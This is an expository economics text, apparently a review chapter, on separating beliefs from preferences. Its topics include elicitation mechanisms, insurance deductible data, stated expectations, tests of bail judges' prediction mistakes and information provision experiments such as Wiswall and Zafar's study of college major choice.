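Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, avoid choosing a model. They ask each person to report probabilities she already knows, and pay her by the quadratic scoring rule. If she reports 0.65 when the true chance is 0.75, they take her belief to be 0.75 when she later reports 0.65 for an uncertain event, such as whether snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861 (an example they gave participants). The correction is the same whether curved utility, probability weighting or something else caused her to report 0.65.

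In their test with 93 people, 15.3 percent of the reports about known chances were exactly one half, when only 5 percent should have been. This is a problem for the method because if someone reports one half for every chance between 0.4 and 0.6, we can't tell which of those chances they have in mind. Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker later proposed adding a fixed sum to one of the payments so that different beliefs would again lead to different reports.

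Offerman and colleagues also applied the correction to beliefs about share performance. If two events cannot both happen, their probabilities should add up to the probability that one or the other happens. The corrected beliefs broke this rule less often than the raw reports, but still broke it sometimes, so attitudes to known risks can't have been the only source of the inconsistency.

Andersen and colleagues point out that the Offerman approach requires the same person to do both tasks, with the same incentives. Their approach can combine one group's lottery choices with another group's forecasts, if both groups come from the same population. I think the Offerman approach is safer where feasible, because the 13-point difference in the election estimates shows how much such estimates can depend on the model.

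### Matching probabilities

We can also ask the woman for her matching probability, *q*, the known chance of winning 100 dollars that she finds as good as winning 100 dollars if it rains. Let *w* be her weighting function, and set the utility of winning nothing at zero. Then

$$w(q)\,u(100) = w(p)\,u(100), \qquad\text{so}\qquad q = p$$

The prize is the same on both sides, so utility cancels. The probability weighting also cancels, as long as she treats known and unknown odds alike. If she has square-root utility, she answers 0.60, and if she weights probabilities as in the earlier example, she answers 0.65. In both cases her answer is her belief, and the analyst doesn't need to know why she dislikes risk.

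Karni's *A Mechanism for Eliciting Probabilities* (2009) describes a method that gives a person a reason to report her probability of rain honestly. She states a probability, and the experimenter draws a number at random between 0 and 1. If the number is no higher than her stated probability, she gets a bet that wins a prize if it rains. If it is higher, she gets a lottery that wins the same prize with the drawn probability.

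Suppose she believes the probability of rain is 0.60 but says 0.50. If the draw is 0.55, she gets a lottery with a 55 percent chance of the larger prize when she would have preferred the bet on rain. If she says 0.70 and the draw is 0.65, she gets the bet when she would have preferred the lottery. Lying never makes her better off, whatever the draw. According to *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance* (Sandroni and Shmaya, 2013), this result requires only that she bets as if rain had a definite probability and always prefers a higher chance of the larger prize.

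However, a false answer costs her little. Saying 0.50 instead of 0.60 lowers her overall chance of winning by half a percentage point, which is worth 50 cents on average when the prize is 100 dollars. Andersen and colleagues consider weak incentives the main practical problem with this mechanism, as with scoring rules, and say that precise answers require large payments.

Participants may also fail to see why it is in their interest to answer honestly. Hao and Houser (2011) compared two versions of the mechanism in the laboratory. In one, participants state a number, as above. The other uses a clock and resembles an ascending auction. The clock version measured beliefs more accurately when enough of the participants were naive.

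### Known and unknown odds

Matching probabilities fail if people don't treat known and unknown odds alike. In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg gave a reason to think they don't. He described two urns, one containing 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and the other containing 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the urn with known proportions, whichever colour wins the prize. Economists call this dislike of unknown odds *ambiguity aversion*.

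Someone like this might have a matching probability of 0.40 for red from the unknown urn and 0.40 for black. These add to only 0.80, although one of the colours is certain to come up, so they can't both be her beliefs.

*The Rich Domain of Uncertainty* (Abdellaoui, Baillon and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes between *sources* of uncertainty, such as the two urns. A person can have ordinary probabilities for events within one source, even if she is more willing to bet on some sources than on others. In the example, she is equally willing to bet on red and on black from the unknown urn, so she gives each a probability of 0.50. The paper's *source function* then converts this belief into her willingness to bet, which here is the same as for a known chance of 0.40.

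Urns make this easy because the two colours are symmetrical. With the weather, the analyst has to find the bettor's beliefs and source function together. Suppose her matching probabilities are 0.50 for rain and 0.30 for dry weather. Both answers fit exactly if she believes that rain has a probability of 0.60 and subtracts 0.10 from every belief when she bets on the weather. They also fit exactly if she believes that rain has a probability of 0.70 and her matching probability is 0.15 + 0.5*p, where p is her belief, which would mean that she also reacts too little to differences in probability.

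We can tell them apart by asking about more events. Suppose we divide the weather into dry, light rain and heavy rain, and find her matching probability for each of the three and for each pair. If the source function is a straight line, *a* + *bp*, her average matching probability for the pairs will exceed her average for the single events by *b*/3. This is true whatever she believes, because her probabilities for the three events add up to 1 and those for the three pairs add up to 2. Once we know *b*, we can find *a* and then her beliefs. We are still assuming the straight line, but bets on a finer division of the weather could test it.

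### Utility that depends on the event

Lotteries on known odds also can't show whether money is worth more to someone in one state than in another. Return to the woman with square-root utility who values the rain ticket at 36 dollars. If money is worth half as much to her when it rains, perhaps because she stays at home, then her indifference means that

$$\tfrac12 p\cdot 10 = \left(\tfrac12 p + 1 - p\right)\cdot 6, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p = 0.75$$

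The right-hand side includes both states because she would have the 36 dollars whatever the weather. She still values the coin toss at 25 dollars, because rain doesn't change the coin's chance of landing heads. Her matching probability for rain is still 0.60, so all her answers are the same as before, but her belief is 0.75.

The election estimates depend on the same assumption. If a student would get less enjoyment from 100 dollars after her candidate lost, her 45 lottery choices would not show it.

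### Insurance deductibles

Outside the laboratory, people often must judge the odds themselves. Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *The Nature of Risk Preferences*, studied 4,170 American households that bought both car and home insurance from one company. Each household chose its *deductible*, the part of a loss that the customer pays, from a menu in which lower deductibles cost more. Barseghyan and colleagues used the company's records, which covered more than a million household-years, to predict each household's probability of making a claim.

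Because the menus had more than two options, curved utility can be separated from distorted probabilities. Suppose a household would pay up to 55 dollars to lower its deductible from 1,000 dollars to 500. If its utility is linear, it must be acting as if the probability of a claim were 0.11, since 0.11 × 500 = 55. It would then pay up to 27.50 dollars to lower the deductible by another 250. If curved utility explains part of the 55 dollars, it will pay less than 27.50, because each dollar matters less to it when the loss is smaller.

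In Barseghyan and colleagues' main estimates, households treated a 2 percent risk as if it were 8 percent, a 5 percent risk as 11 percent and a 10 percent risk as 16 percent. The households may have known the risks and given small probabilities too much weight, thought that claims were more common than they are, or done some of each. Barseghyan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these explanations with their data. Telling households the true rates would help only those who had them wrong.

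State-dependent utility could also produce these choices. A household that knew a 5 percent risk exactly would treat it as 11 percent if a dollar were worth 2.3 times as much after an accident. But that factor would have to be 4.3 for the 2 percent risk and only 1.7 for the 10 percent risk. It is hard to see why rarer losses should make money so much more valuable, so state-dependent utility seems unlikely to explain the choices fully.

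Barseghyan, Molinari and colleagues (2013), in *Distinguishing Probability Weighting from Risk Misperceptions in Field Data*, suggest a way to separate weighting from mistaken beliefs when people insure against two different losses. In the standard modern theory of weighting, if the larger loss has probability *p*₁ and the smaller has probability *p*₂, the larger gets the weight *w*(*p*₁) and the smaller gets *w*(*p*₁ + *p*₂) − *w*(*p*₁). A household's choice of home deductible can therefore change the weight it puts on a car accident, but it doesn't change a mistaken belief about how likely an accident is.

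In an example from Barseghyan and colleagues, two losses each have a probability of 10 percent, but the weighting function gives the larger a weight of about 0.15 and the smaller about 0.04. If a household raises its car deductible above its home deductible, a car accident becomes the larger loss and its weight rises from 0.04 to 0.15, so households have a reason to keep the two deductibles equal. In their simulation of 5,000 households, the correlation between the two deductibles was 0.70 under weighting and 0.05 under mistaken beliefs. When they fitted the model of mistaken beliefs to the choices generated by weighting, it still predicted a correlation of only 0.03.

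This test assumes that households think about both policies together. In their study of the 4,170 households, Barseghyan and colleagues assumed that households consider each policy separately, partly because people often make related choices one at a time. A household that chose this way would have no reason to match its deductibles, even if it weighted probabilities, so uncorrelated deductibles would not prove that households had mistaken beliefs. Some households might also choose equal deductibles because they are easier to remember.

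## Can the analyst assume that beliefs are correct, or ask people what they believe?

The insured households in the previous section acted as if a 5 percent risk of a claim were 11 percent. If we could be sure that they knew the true rate, we could rule out mistaken beliefs and attribute the whole gap to their preferences. Economists often assume exactly this. Under *rational expectations*, people's beliefs equal the true probabilities given what they know, so the analyst can estimate those probabilities from records of what happened and put them in place of the beliefs. (In models of competition, the assumption also covers firms' forecasts of their rivals.)

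The walker who was indifferent about the umbrella revealed only that *pL* = 1. Suppose it rains on half of all grey mornings. If we assume she knows this, *p* is 0.5 and *L* must be 2. This method needs only a rainfall record. But if she actually believes that the probability of rain is 0.1, *L* is 10, and we have underestimated how much she minds getting wet by a factor of five.

We also need to know what information she has. Suppose she has heard a forecast that gives some grey mornings an 80 percent chance of rain and the others a 20 percent chance. The correct belief is then 0.8 or 0.2, and her indifference implies that *L* is 1.25 or 5. As Manski points out, economists who assume rational expectations usually also assume that their own model of the world is right and that they know what information people have.

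### Students who learn from older graduates

Manski (1993), in *Adolescent Econometricians*, asks how young people could learn what they would gain from going to college. They can see what graduates earn, but not what the same people would have earned without a degree. Labour economists face the same problem, and after 30 years and perhaps hundreds of studies they still handled it in very different ways. Manski finds it hard to accept that adolescents already know what they would gain.

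In his model, students enrol if the income they expect from college and their taste for studying make college better than going straight to work. They base their forecasts on the incomes of the previous generation's graduates. In some versions of the model, they can also see how able those graduates were.

Suppose half of all students are very able and would gain 10,000 dollars a year from college, while the rest would gain 2,000. The burden of studying varies from student to student, from the equivalent of 0 to 12,000 dollars a year, with every amount equally common in both groups.

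| How students forecast their gain | Very able students who enrol | Other students who enrol |
|---|---|---|
| From graduates of the same ability | 83% | 17% |
| From all graduates | 50% | 50% |

In the second row, everybody expects to gain 6,000 dollars. Half of each group considers the burden of studying smaller than this gain and enrols. The graduates gain 6,000 dollars on average, although nobody in the example gains that amount, so the next generation expects the same. Manski describes such expectations as fulfilled but systematically incorrect.

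Every student weighed the expected gain against the burden of studying. An analyst who saw the second row and assumed rational expectations might still make the mistake described in the first section and conclude that students don't care about earnings.

The world in this example never changes, and experience keeps confirming the students' forecast, so the argument that people learn from experience does not support rational expectations here.

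The analyst may not know the true gains either. In the first row, graduates gain about $8,700 on average, although the average student would gain only $6,000, because the students with the most to gain are the most likely to enrol. To correct for this, the analyst needs to know how students decide, which is what the analyst was trying to learn from their choices.

### Asking for probabilities

In his 2004 article, Manski argued that economists should ask people for their beliefs as numerical probabilities. He found little scientific basis for economists' long-held view that one should believe what people do, not what they say. The economist Thomas Juster had shown in 1966 that consumers' stated probabilities of buying something predicted their purchases better than yes-or-no answers did, but economists began collecting such probabilities systematically only about 25 years later.

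People who use the same words to describe how likely something is may have different probabilities in mind. When Manski asked 50 people about voting in the 2000 American presidential election, ten said they would "probably" vote. One of these ten put the chance at 40 percent, another at 78 percent, and six at 100 percent. *Eliciting Student Expectations of the Returns to Schooling* (Dominitz and Manski, 1994) reports that even high school students can answer such questions about their future earnings. The students' forecasts varied considerably, although most expected a degree to raise their earnings.

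Survey questions about beliefs need careful wording. If we ask a student what she would earn if she chose college, she may reason that she would choose it only if she turned out to be good at her studies. Her answer would then be too high to use in estimating how much college itself adds to her earnings. Dominitz and Manski's questions gave no reason why the student might end up with or without a degree, but Manski isn't sure that the students understood the difference between having a degree and choosing to get one.

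Stated beliefs are sometimes close to the facts and sometimes far from them. In a 1994 survey of American workers, men put their chance of having no health insurance a year later at 15 percent on average, and 15 percent of men in the following year's survey had none. But they put their risk of a burglary at 16 percent, and only 5 percent reported one. An analyst who used the true burglary rate to explain why these men bought alarms would overestimate, by a factor of about three, how much they minded being burgled.

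Some answers are hard to take literally. Americans aged 15 and 16 put their chance of dying before age 20 at 20 percent on average, when the historical rate was 0.4 percent. Their answers about school, work and other events were mostly sensible, so they could evidently use the scale.

### Putting the answers into a choice model

Adeline Delavande applied this approach to birth control in *Pill, Patch or Shot?*. She interviewed a small sample of sexually active young women in Chicago. For each contraceptive, she asked how likely they thought they were to become pregnant, catch a sexually transmitted disease or have side effects. She then combined their answers with data on the contraceptives they had chosen.

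A simplified version with two methods and one risk shows how this works. Let *r* be the probability of pregnancy that woman *i* states for each method. Under the logit rule,

$$\ln\frac{P_i(\text{pill})}{P_i(\text{condom})} = c + \gamma\,\big(r_i^{\text{condom}} - r_i^{\text{pill}}\big)$$

where γ measures how much women want to avoid pregnancy, and *c* covers everything else about the two methods, such as convenience. Suppose one group of women thinks condoms carry a risk 10 percentage points higher than the pill, and 82 percent of them choose the pill. Another group thinks the difference is 5 points, and 62 percent choose the pill. The log odds are about 1.5 and 0.5, so 5 points of risk are worth 1 unit. This makes γ equal to 20 and *c* equal to −0.5.

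If we instead assumed that every woman knew the same published failure rates, the difference in risk would be the same for everyone. We could then estimate only the sum of the two terms on the right, and we would have to attribute the groups' different choices to different tastes.

The women's beliefs were on average consistent with actual outcomes in the population but varied substantially among them. Delavande found that effectiveness, protection against disease and a partner's disapproval mattered most to the women's choices.

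This approach only requires people to report what they believe, even if they are wrong. But Manski notes that the analyst must still make untestable assumptions about how tastes vary in the population. In the example, we assumed that both groups had the same γ and *c*.

### Rounding, careless answers and wishful thinking

People usually round their answers to the nearest 5 percent, though near 0 and 100 they often use single percentage points. They also say 50 percent somewhat more often than 45 or 55. Rounding a job-loss risk from 17 to 15 percent does little harm, but an answer of 50 may mean that someone has no idea.

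Random errors in people's answers make beliefs seem less important than they are. Suppose half of the 5-point gap between the two groups of women comes from careless answers. Their actual beliefs then differ by 2.5 points, but that still changes the log odds by 1, so γ is 40 rather than 20.

People's tastes may also shape their beliefs. A woman who likes the pill because it is convenient may persuade herself that condoms often fail. Suppose the first group likes the pill more than the second for such reasons, so that *c* is 0.5 for the first group and 0 for the second. The same choices and answers now imply that γ is only 10. A better questionnaire would not remove this problem, because the women could already be reporting their beliefs sincerely. The analyst needs something that changed their beliefs without changing their tastes.

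It can also be unclear whose beliefs to measure. Attanasio and Kaufmann (2014) found important differences between what mothers expected their children to earn and what the children themselves expected. Using the child's actual earnings in a model of schooling would hide this disagreement, but asking both mother and child doesn't show whose forecast guided the schooling decision.

*Subjective expectations and demand for contraception* (2025) develops the method further in a study of women in Mozambique who did not want to become pregnant. An earlier version, *Subjective expectations*, reports that 44 percent of women who want to avoid pregnancy but don't use contraception give breastfeeding, absent periods or infrequent sex as the main reason. These women may be underestimating their risk, in which case correcting their beliefs could increase contraceptive use.

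### Testing rational expectations

Analysts can also use stated beliefs to test whether people have rational expectations. If someone's earnings forecast is correct given what she knows, her actual earnings equal the forecast plus a surprise that averages zero whatever the forecast was. Across many people, earnings should therefore have the same average as the forecasts and be at least as spread out. Suppose half of a group expect to earn 20,000 dollars and half expect 60,000, but everyone earns 40,000. The averages match, but earnings are less spread out than the forecasts, so the group's expectations can't be rational.

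*Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel, 2020) turned this idea into a statistical test. The test needs only the overall distributions of forecasts and outcomes, so the two can come from different surveys whose respondents cannot be matched. When applied to earnings, it strongly rejected rational expectations, even though people's forecasts tended to be right on average. Careless answers could cause a false rejection by spreading out the forecasts, but the test allows for such errors under some restrictions.

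Passing the test doesn't prove that beliefs are rational. The students who all expected to gain 6,000 dollars would pass, because the graduates among them gained 10,000 or 2,000, which averages to 6,000. We would have to compare forecasts with outcomes separately for each level of ability to see the mistake.

### Discrimination from dislike or from error

Economists usually distinguish two reasons why an employer might treat two groups differently. *Taste-based discrimination* comes from disliking one group, and *statistical discrimination* comes from believing that its members are less productive on average. Researchers who try to tell the two apart often assume that the employer's beliefs are accurate.

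Suppose an employer offers workers from group A 20 dollars an hour and workers from group B 18, although both groups produce 20 dollars' worth an hour. If he knows this, his dislike of group B must be equivalent to a loss of 2 dollars an hour. But he may have no dislike of group B and think they produce only 18 dollars' worth, or he may think they produce 19 and have a dislike equivalent to 1 dollar. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues call the set of all combinations of belief and dislike that lead to the same wage gap an *isodiscrimination curve* in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*.

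Ignoring mistaken beliefs can also make discrimination look partly justified. If group B produces 19 dollars' worth, an analyst who assumes accurate beliefs will attribute half the gap to a real difference in productivity and half to dislike. But a mistaken belief that group B produces 18 dollars' worth would explain the whole gap.

In the version of their paper published in 2025, Bohren and colleagues review empirical economics papers on discrimination from 1990 to 2018. They report that most of the papers tried to separate taste from statistical discrimination, but fewer than 7 percent considered inaccurate beliefs. They also ran an experiment to show how researchers can distinguish dislike, accurate beliefs and inaccurate beliefs.

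If the employer tells us that group B produces 18 dollars' worth, his stated belief accounts for the whole gap. But he may be saying so to excuse his dislike of the group, or may have come to believe it because of that dislike. Experimenters can investigate this by telling employers the facts and seeing whether their offers change.

### Do bail judges make mistakes?

Court records show which defendants judges released and whether those defendants returned to court. Under some assumptions, this is enough to detect judges' mistakes, even though nobody asks judges to write down the probability that a defendant will miss a court date.

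Suppose a judge must release or detain a defendant who would miss court with probability *p*. Let *a* be how bad she considers releasing someone who then misses court, and *b* how bad she considers detaining someone who would have come. She should release the defendant if *ap* is less than *b*(1 − *p*), which means that

$$p < \frac{b}{a+b}$$

If a judge thinks a missed court date is four times as bad as a needless detention, her threshold for detaining a defendant is a 0.2 risk of missing court. Another judge may have a threshold of 0.4 but mistake a risk of 0.2 for one of 0.4. Both would be undecided about whether to detain the same defendant.

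In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) asks whether any thresholds, combined with accurate beliefs, could explain a judge's decisions. The judge may know things the records leave out, such as how the defendant behaved in court, and Rambachan doesn't assume anything about what those things are. This avoids one of Manski's objections to rational expectations, which is that the analyst has to know what information people have.

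The test relies on an exclusion restriction, which assumes that some recorded facts, such as earlier missed court dates, can affect how risky the judge thinks a defendant is but not how bad she considers each kind of error. Other facts, such as race and age, can affect both. Among defendants of the same race and age, she must then apply a single risk threshold. If her beliefs are accurate, the defendants she releases with any given record can't have an average risk above that threshold, and those she detains can't have an average risk below it. So when defendants of the same race and age are grouped by record, the released group with the highest average risk must be no riskier than the detained group with the lowest.

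However, we can't observe how often detained people would have missed court. Rambachan limits the possibilities by using the fact that New York City assigns cases to judges more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 95 of every 100 defendants with clean records, and 5 of them miss court. The 5 she detained might all have missed court too, so the total would be at most 10 in 100.

A stricter judge sees similar defendants. She releases 80 of every 100, and 4 of them miss court. At most 10 of the 100 would miss court if all were released, so at most 6 of the 20 she detained, or 30 percent, would have. If 40 percent of the defendants with bad records whom she released missed court, she wrongly ranked them as less risky than the defendants she detained. Whatever her threshold, she would have done better to detain more defendants with bad records and release more with clean ones.

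In the 2022 draft, Rambachan applied this test to the 25 judges who heard the most cases in New York between 2008 and 2013. Each heard at least 5,000 cases. The records contain too many combinations of facts to compare every pair, so Rambachan sorted defendants into ten levels of predicted risk, using a machine-learning model trained on defendants whom other judges had released. The table shows the share of judges who failed the test.

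| Facts that may affect how bad the judge considers each error | Judges who failed | After allowing for 25 separate tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 24% |
| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 56% | 32% |

The paper's main finding is that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic mistakes, which here means 5 of the 25 busiest judges. The other 20 may make mistakes too, because the test detects only errors large enough to show up despite the missing data. Results were similar when Rambachan counted new arrests as well as missed court dates.

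A judge who fails the test could still have accurate beliefs if the exclusion restriction is wrong. For example, none of the four versions in the table allows for a judge who is more reluctant to detain women. Women made up 19.7 percent of the defendants these judges released and 10.6 percent of those they detained. The difference might be because women were less risky, but a judge who released risky women and detained safer men because of that reluctance could fail the test without misjudging anyone's risk.

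Rambachan proves that a restriction of this kind is necessary. If every recorded fact may affect how bad the judge considers each error, she can have a different threshold for every kind of defendant. Her decisions are then consistent with accurate beliefs as long as the people she detained could have been at least as risky as similar people she released. The exclusion restriction also isn't enough without limits on the missing data, because the judge might have known exactly who would miss court and detained only those people.

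Rambachan also estimates that the beliefs of the judges who failed differed too little between the safest and the riskiest defendants. In an example from the draft, two groups have true risks of 20 and 80 percent, and a judge thinks the risks are 33 and 67 percent. The odds for the riskier group are 16 times those for the safer group, but she thinks they are only 4 times as high. A judge who put the risks at 43 and 75 percent would make the same relative error. An analyst can estimate this relative error from the data, but not which pair of beliefs she holds, because a higher threshold can offset a general overestimate of risk.

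The estimates don't show why the judges reacted too little. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on artificial intelligence and judicial decisions, suggests that judges respond to irrelevant cues as well as to useful information. A judge who did so would detain some safe defendants and release some risky ones, even if she knew what a bad record implied.

Correcting these mistakes doesn't require agreeing on how bad each kind of error is. Rambachan estimates that letting an algorithm decide only the cases at the extremes of predicted risk, where the judges erred, would do at least as well as the judges. He scores outcomes by a weighted average of missed court dates and detentions, and the result holds for any weights. But replacing the judges in all cases could, for some weights, make the worst-case outcome up to 25 percent worse, so that choice depends partly on how bad one considers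 each kind of error.

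## What is learned by giving people information and watching their choices change?

People's tastes may shape the beliefs they state, as with the women choosing contraceptives. Accurate information can help separate the two, because it may change people's beliefs without changing their tastes. In an *information provision experiment*, researchers ask people what they believe and what they would choose, give some or all of them true information, and then ask again. If those who become more pessimistic about an option also become less likely to choose it, the size of the change in their choices shows how much that belief matters to them.

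### Comparing people with themselves

Consider a student who is choosing between engineering and the humanities. Under the logit rule, her log odds of choosing engineering are

$$\ln\frac{P_E}{P_H} = \tau + \beta\,\ln\frac{w_E}{w_H}$$

where *w* is the pay she expects with each degree and β is how strongly she responds to pay. Everything else that makes her favour or avoid engineering, such as how much she enjoys maths, goes into τ. Her answers so far fit any β, because we can always adjust τ to match.

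Now suppose we show her what graduates actually earn and ask both questions again. If we mark the new answers with a prime and subtract the old ones,

$$\ln\frac{P'_E}{P'_H} - \ln\frac{P_E}{P_H} = \beta\left[\ln\frac{w'_E}{w'_H} - \ln\frac{w_E}{w_H}\right]$$

As long as the figures haven't changed her tastes, τ drops out, so we don't need to know how large it is or how it varies across students.

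Suppose she first expects to earn 80,000 dollars a year as an engineer, and her odds of choosing engineering are 0.50. After seeing the figures she expects 64,000 dollars, and her odds fall to 0.45. Her expectations for the humanities stay the same. Then

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(0.45/0.50)}{\ln(64{,}000/80{,}000)} = \frac{-0.105}{-0.223} \approx 0.47$$

so a 10 percent rise in expected engineering pay would raise her odds by about 4.6 percent.

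Another student expected 64,000 dollars from the start, and her odds are 0.35. If we had compared the two students before giving them any information, we would have estimated β at 1.6. But the second student may expect less pay partly because she dislikes engineering and doubts she would be good at it. If her β is also 0.47, her lower expectations lower the odds only from 0.50 to 0.45, and the rest of the gap comes from τ.

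The subtraction also removes some errors in what people report. If wishful thinking leads the first student to overstate engineering pay by 10 percent both times, the ratio of her two answers is still correct.

However, people may answer differently the second time just because they have had longer to think. We can estimate this drift from students whose expectations did not change. If their odds typically fell from 0.50 to 0.48, the information accounts only for the first student's further fall from 0.48 to 0.45, and β is 0.29. *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments* (Balla-Elliott, 2023; latest version 2025) proves that the answers fit any β unless some people's beliefs stay almost the same or we assume that there is no drift.

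### How much do students care about pay?

*Determinants of College Major Choice* (Wiswall and Zafar, 2011), a working paper that became a journal article in 2015, applied this method to 488 students at New York University. In a 2010 online survey, the students stated how likely they were to end up in each of four groups of majors or to drop out, and what they would expect to earn at different ages in each case. They also answered questions about their ability, working hours and marriage prospects.

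Wiswall and Zafar then showed the students official statistics about 30-year-olds. For example, women with a degree in economics or business who worked full time earned 60,730 dollars on average, but the students had guessed 79,600. Women with engineering or computing degrees earned 75,086 dollars, and those with humanities degrees earned 49,154.

Students lowered their own expected pay in economics and business by 12 percent on average, and raised their expected pay if they dropped out by 33 percent. But a student who had underestimated average pay in a field by 10 percent raised her own expectation by only about 0.8 percent. This small response may have been reasonable, because these students had much higher test scores than most and could expect their careers to differ from the average.

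The table shows the estimates of β, with the humanities as the alternative to each other option.

| Comparison | All students | First- and second-year students |
|---|---|---|
| Different students, before the information | 1.61 | 1.64 |
| Each student before and after | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| The same, without revisions of more than 50,000 dollars | 0.28 | 0.39 |

In the full sample, comparing different students suggests that someone who expects 20 percent less pay in a field has 30 percent lower odds of choosing it. The before-and-after estimate is that the odds are only 3 percent lower. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out no effect, though the other before-and-after estimates do rule it out at the usual 5 percent level. Wiswall and Zafar conclude that comparing different students greatly exaggerates the effect of pay, because students expect to earn more in the fields they like.

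They also fitted a fuller model that includes the students' other answers and their uncertainty about future pay. To see what drives the choices, they started with students who were equally likely to choose every option and added one influence at a time. Expected pay raised the average odds of economics or business, relative to the humanities, from 1 to 1.04. Beliefs about ability, working hours and marriage then lowered them to 1.03, and tastes to 0.76. For engineering, pay raised the odds to 1.03, but tastes and the other influences together lowered them to 0.17.

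"Tastes" here means everything that stayed the same during the few minutes between the two sets of answers. That includes the difficulty of changing subject partway through a degree, which probably explains why younger students responded more to pay. It also includes any beliefs that the survey didn't ask about and the statistics didn't change. Men had stronger tastes than women for every alternative to the humanities. Men may enjoy engineering more, or women may expect engineering firms to be less pleasant places to work. The experiment separates beliefs about pay from everything else, but it can't show how much of the rest is belief and how much is value.

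### Comparing randomly chosen groups

Every student had seen all the statistics by the end of the survey, so Wiswall and Zafar had to compare each student's answers before and after seeing them. Many researchers instead give different information to randomly chosen groups. Tastes then don't have to stay fixed, because they are the same on average in every group. The researcher divides the difference between the groups' average choices by the difference between their average beliefs. This is an *instrumental-variable* estimate, with random assignment as the instrument, just as buyers' income was the instrument in estimating the supply curve.

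*Designing Information Provision Experiments* (Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart, 2023) reviews work of this kind in fields from macroeconomics to health. It also gives advice on how to measure beliefs before and after, what information to give, whom to recruit, how many people to include, and how to handle participants who try to please the experimenter.

One important choice is what to tell the comparison group. In a *passive* design, that group receives no information. Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion told some firms that professional forecasters expected economic growth of 4 percent on average, and told others nothing. In an *active* design, both groups receive information, but the figures differ. Settele told some people that women earn 74 percent of what men earn and told others 94 percent, both truthful estimates. People who believed in a larger gap became more supportive of policies for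 gender equality. By the standard calculation, an increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much people's answers vary) in the perceived gap raised support by about 0.1 standard deviations.

*Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments* (Vilfort and Zhang, 2023) compares the two designs. An active design works only if people find both figures equally credible, which is harder to achieve when the figures are far apart. An active design may also be less useful for policy, as Haaland and colleagues also note, because a government considering an information campaign wants to know the effect of telling people something, not of telling them one figure instead of another.

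### When information changes more than one belief

Statistics about pay may also change a student's other beliefs. Suppose the figures convinced the first student that engineers are often out of work, and that this alone would have lowered her odds from 0.50 to 0.475. Lower expected pay then accounts only for the fall from 0.475 to 0.45, and β is 0.24 instead of 0.47.

This can happen with real statistics. Wiswall and Zafar gave students information about pay and employment, not about their own ability, but after reading it the students ranked their ability in engineering 11 places higher out of 100. The fuller model accounts for this change because the survey asked about ability. But no survey can ask about everything, and the estimates in the table account only for expected pay.

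Giving people a forecast usually makes them more certain as well as changing what they expect, and both may affect the choices of someone who dislikes risk. An active design can help by giving two groups different figures. In standard models of learning, both groups become equally certain, so certainty doesn't explain any difference in their choices. But Vilfort and Zhang point out that information about inflation may also change people's expectations of economic growth. If a higher inflation figure makes people expect lower growth, the groups will differ in both beliefs, and we can't attribute the difference in their choices to inflation expectations alone. Researchers can check for this by also asking people what growth they expect.

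### Attention, mood and the wish to please

Information can also change choices without changing any belief. A student who has just read a table of salaries may think more about money. Wiswall and Zafar acknowledge this possibility, and something besides expected pay seems to have changed in their data. After seeing the statistics, students expected about 3 percent less pay in engineering and 3 percent more in the humanities. Yet their average chance of finishing with an engineering degree rose from 6.7 to 9.0 percent, and their chance of a humanities degree fell from 42.6 to 38.7 percent.

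Greater attention to pay or the students' new confidence in their ability could explain this. The estimates allow for an average shift towards or away from each subject, so these changes would bias them only if the effect was larger for students who revised their expected pay more. An active design reduces the problem because both groups read about the same topic.

Emotions are harder to deal with. Jäger and colleagues told German workers what similar workers earned, to test whether changing their beliefs about what they could earn elsewhere would change their plans to look for a new job or ask for a raise. But a worker who learns that similar workers earn more may ask for a raise because he feels cheated, even if he doesn't think he could find a better job. An active design wouldn't solve this, since a higher figure might make him angrier. Vilfort and Zhang's method allows for emotions that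 affect how people form their beliefs, but only if they don't also affect choices directly. A researcher could ask workers how fair they think their pay is and see whether those who feel most cheated account for the result.

Participants may also guess what the experimenter hopes to find and answer accordingly. Wiswall and Zafar think this is unlikely in their survey because it was anonymous and online, and students had no incentive to change their answers. But a student who has just lowered her estimate of what she would earn in a subject may feel that she ought to lower her stated chance of choosing it too, even if she isn't trying to please anyone. Actual choices made later are more convincing. Few firms would change their staffing to please a researcher, and Kumar and colleagues recorded what firms did six months after hearing the forecast.

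Waiting six months creates a different problem, because the effect on beliefs may fade. Suppose the forecast raises a firm's expected growth by 2 percentage points at first, but only 1 point remains when the firm decides how many people to hire. If we divide the change in hiring by 2, we will underestimate the firm's response by half. Asking about beliefs again at the time of the decision would avoid this.

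Wiswall and Zafar surveyed 115 of the students in their study again in early 2012. The students' expected pay and choice of subject were more closely related to the revised answers they had given after seeing the statistics than to their original answers. This suggests the information had a lasting effect. However, fewer than a quarter of the original students took part in the 2012 survey, and the revised answers might have been a better guide simply because the students had thought more carefully by the time they gave them.

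### Whose responses count most?

Even if information changes only the intended belief, people differ in how much that belief shifts and in how strongly their choices respond to the shift. The usual calculations can then give a misleading average of those responses.

Suppose half the firms in an experiment expect growth of 2 percent and the other half expect 6 percent, and we tell a random group of them that forecasters expect 4 percent. The pessimistic firms we tell raise their forecast by 2 points and hire one more worker per point, so they hire two more. The optimistic firms we tell lower their forecast by only 1 point, but they hire three fewer workers per point, so they hire three fewer. On average, the firms we told expect 0.5 points more growth than the others and hire 0.5 fewer workers. Dividing the difference in hiring by the difference in expected growth gives −1, which suggests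 that firms hire fewer people when they expect more growth, although every firm in the experiment hires more.

The optimistic firms enter the average with a *negative weight*. We can correct this by reversing the signs for firms whose original forecast was above 4 percent. The average changes are then 1.5 points and 2.5 workers, or 1.67 workers per point. This is still below the true average of 2 because the pessimistic firms changed their beliefs twice as much and so count twice as much.

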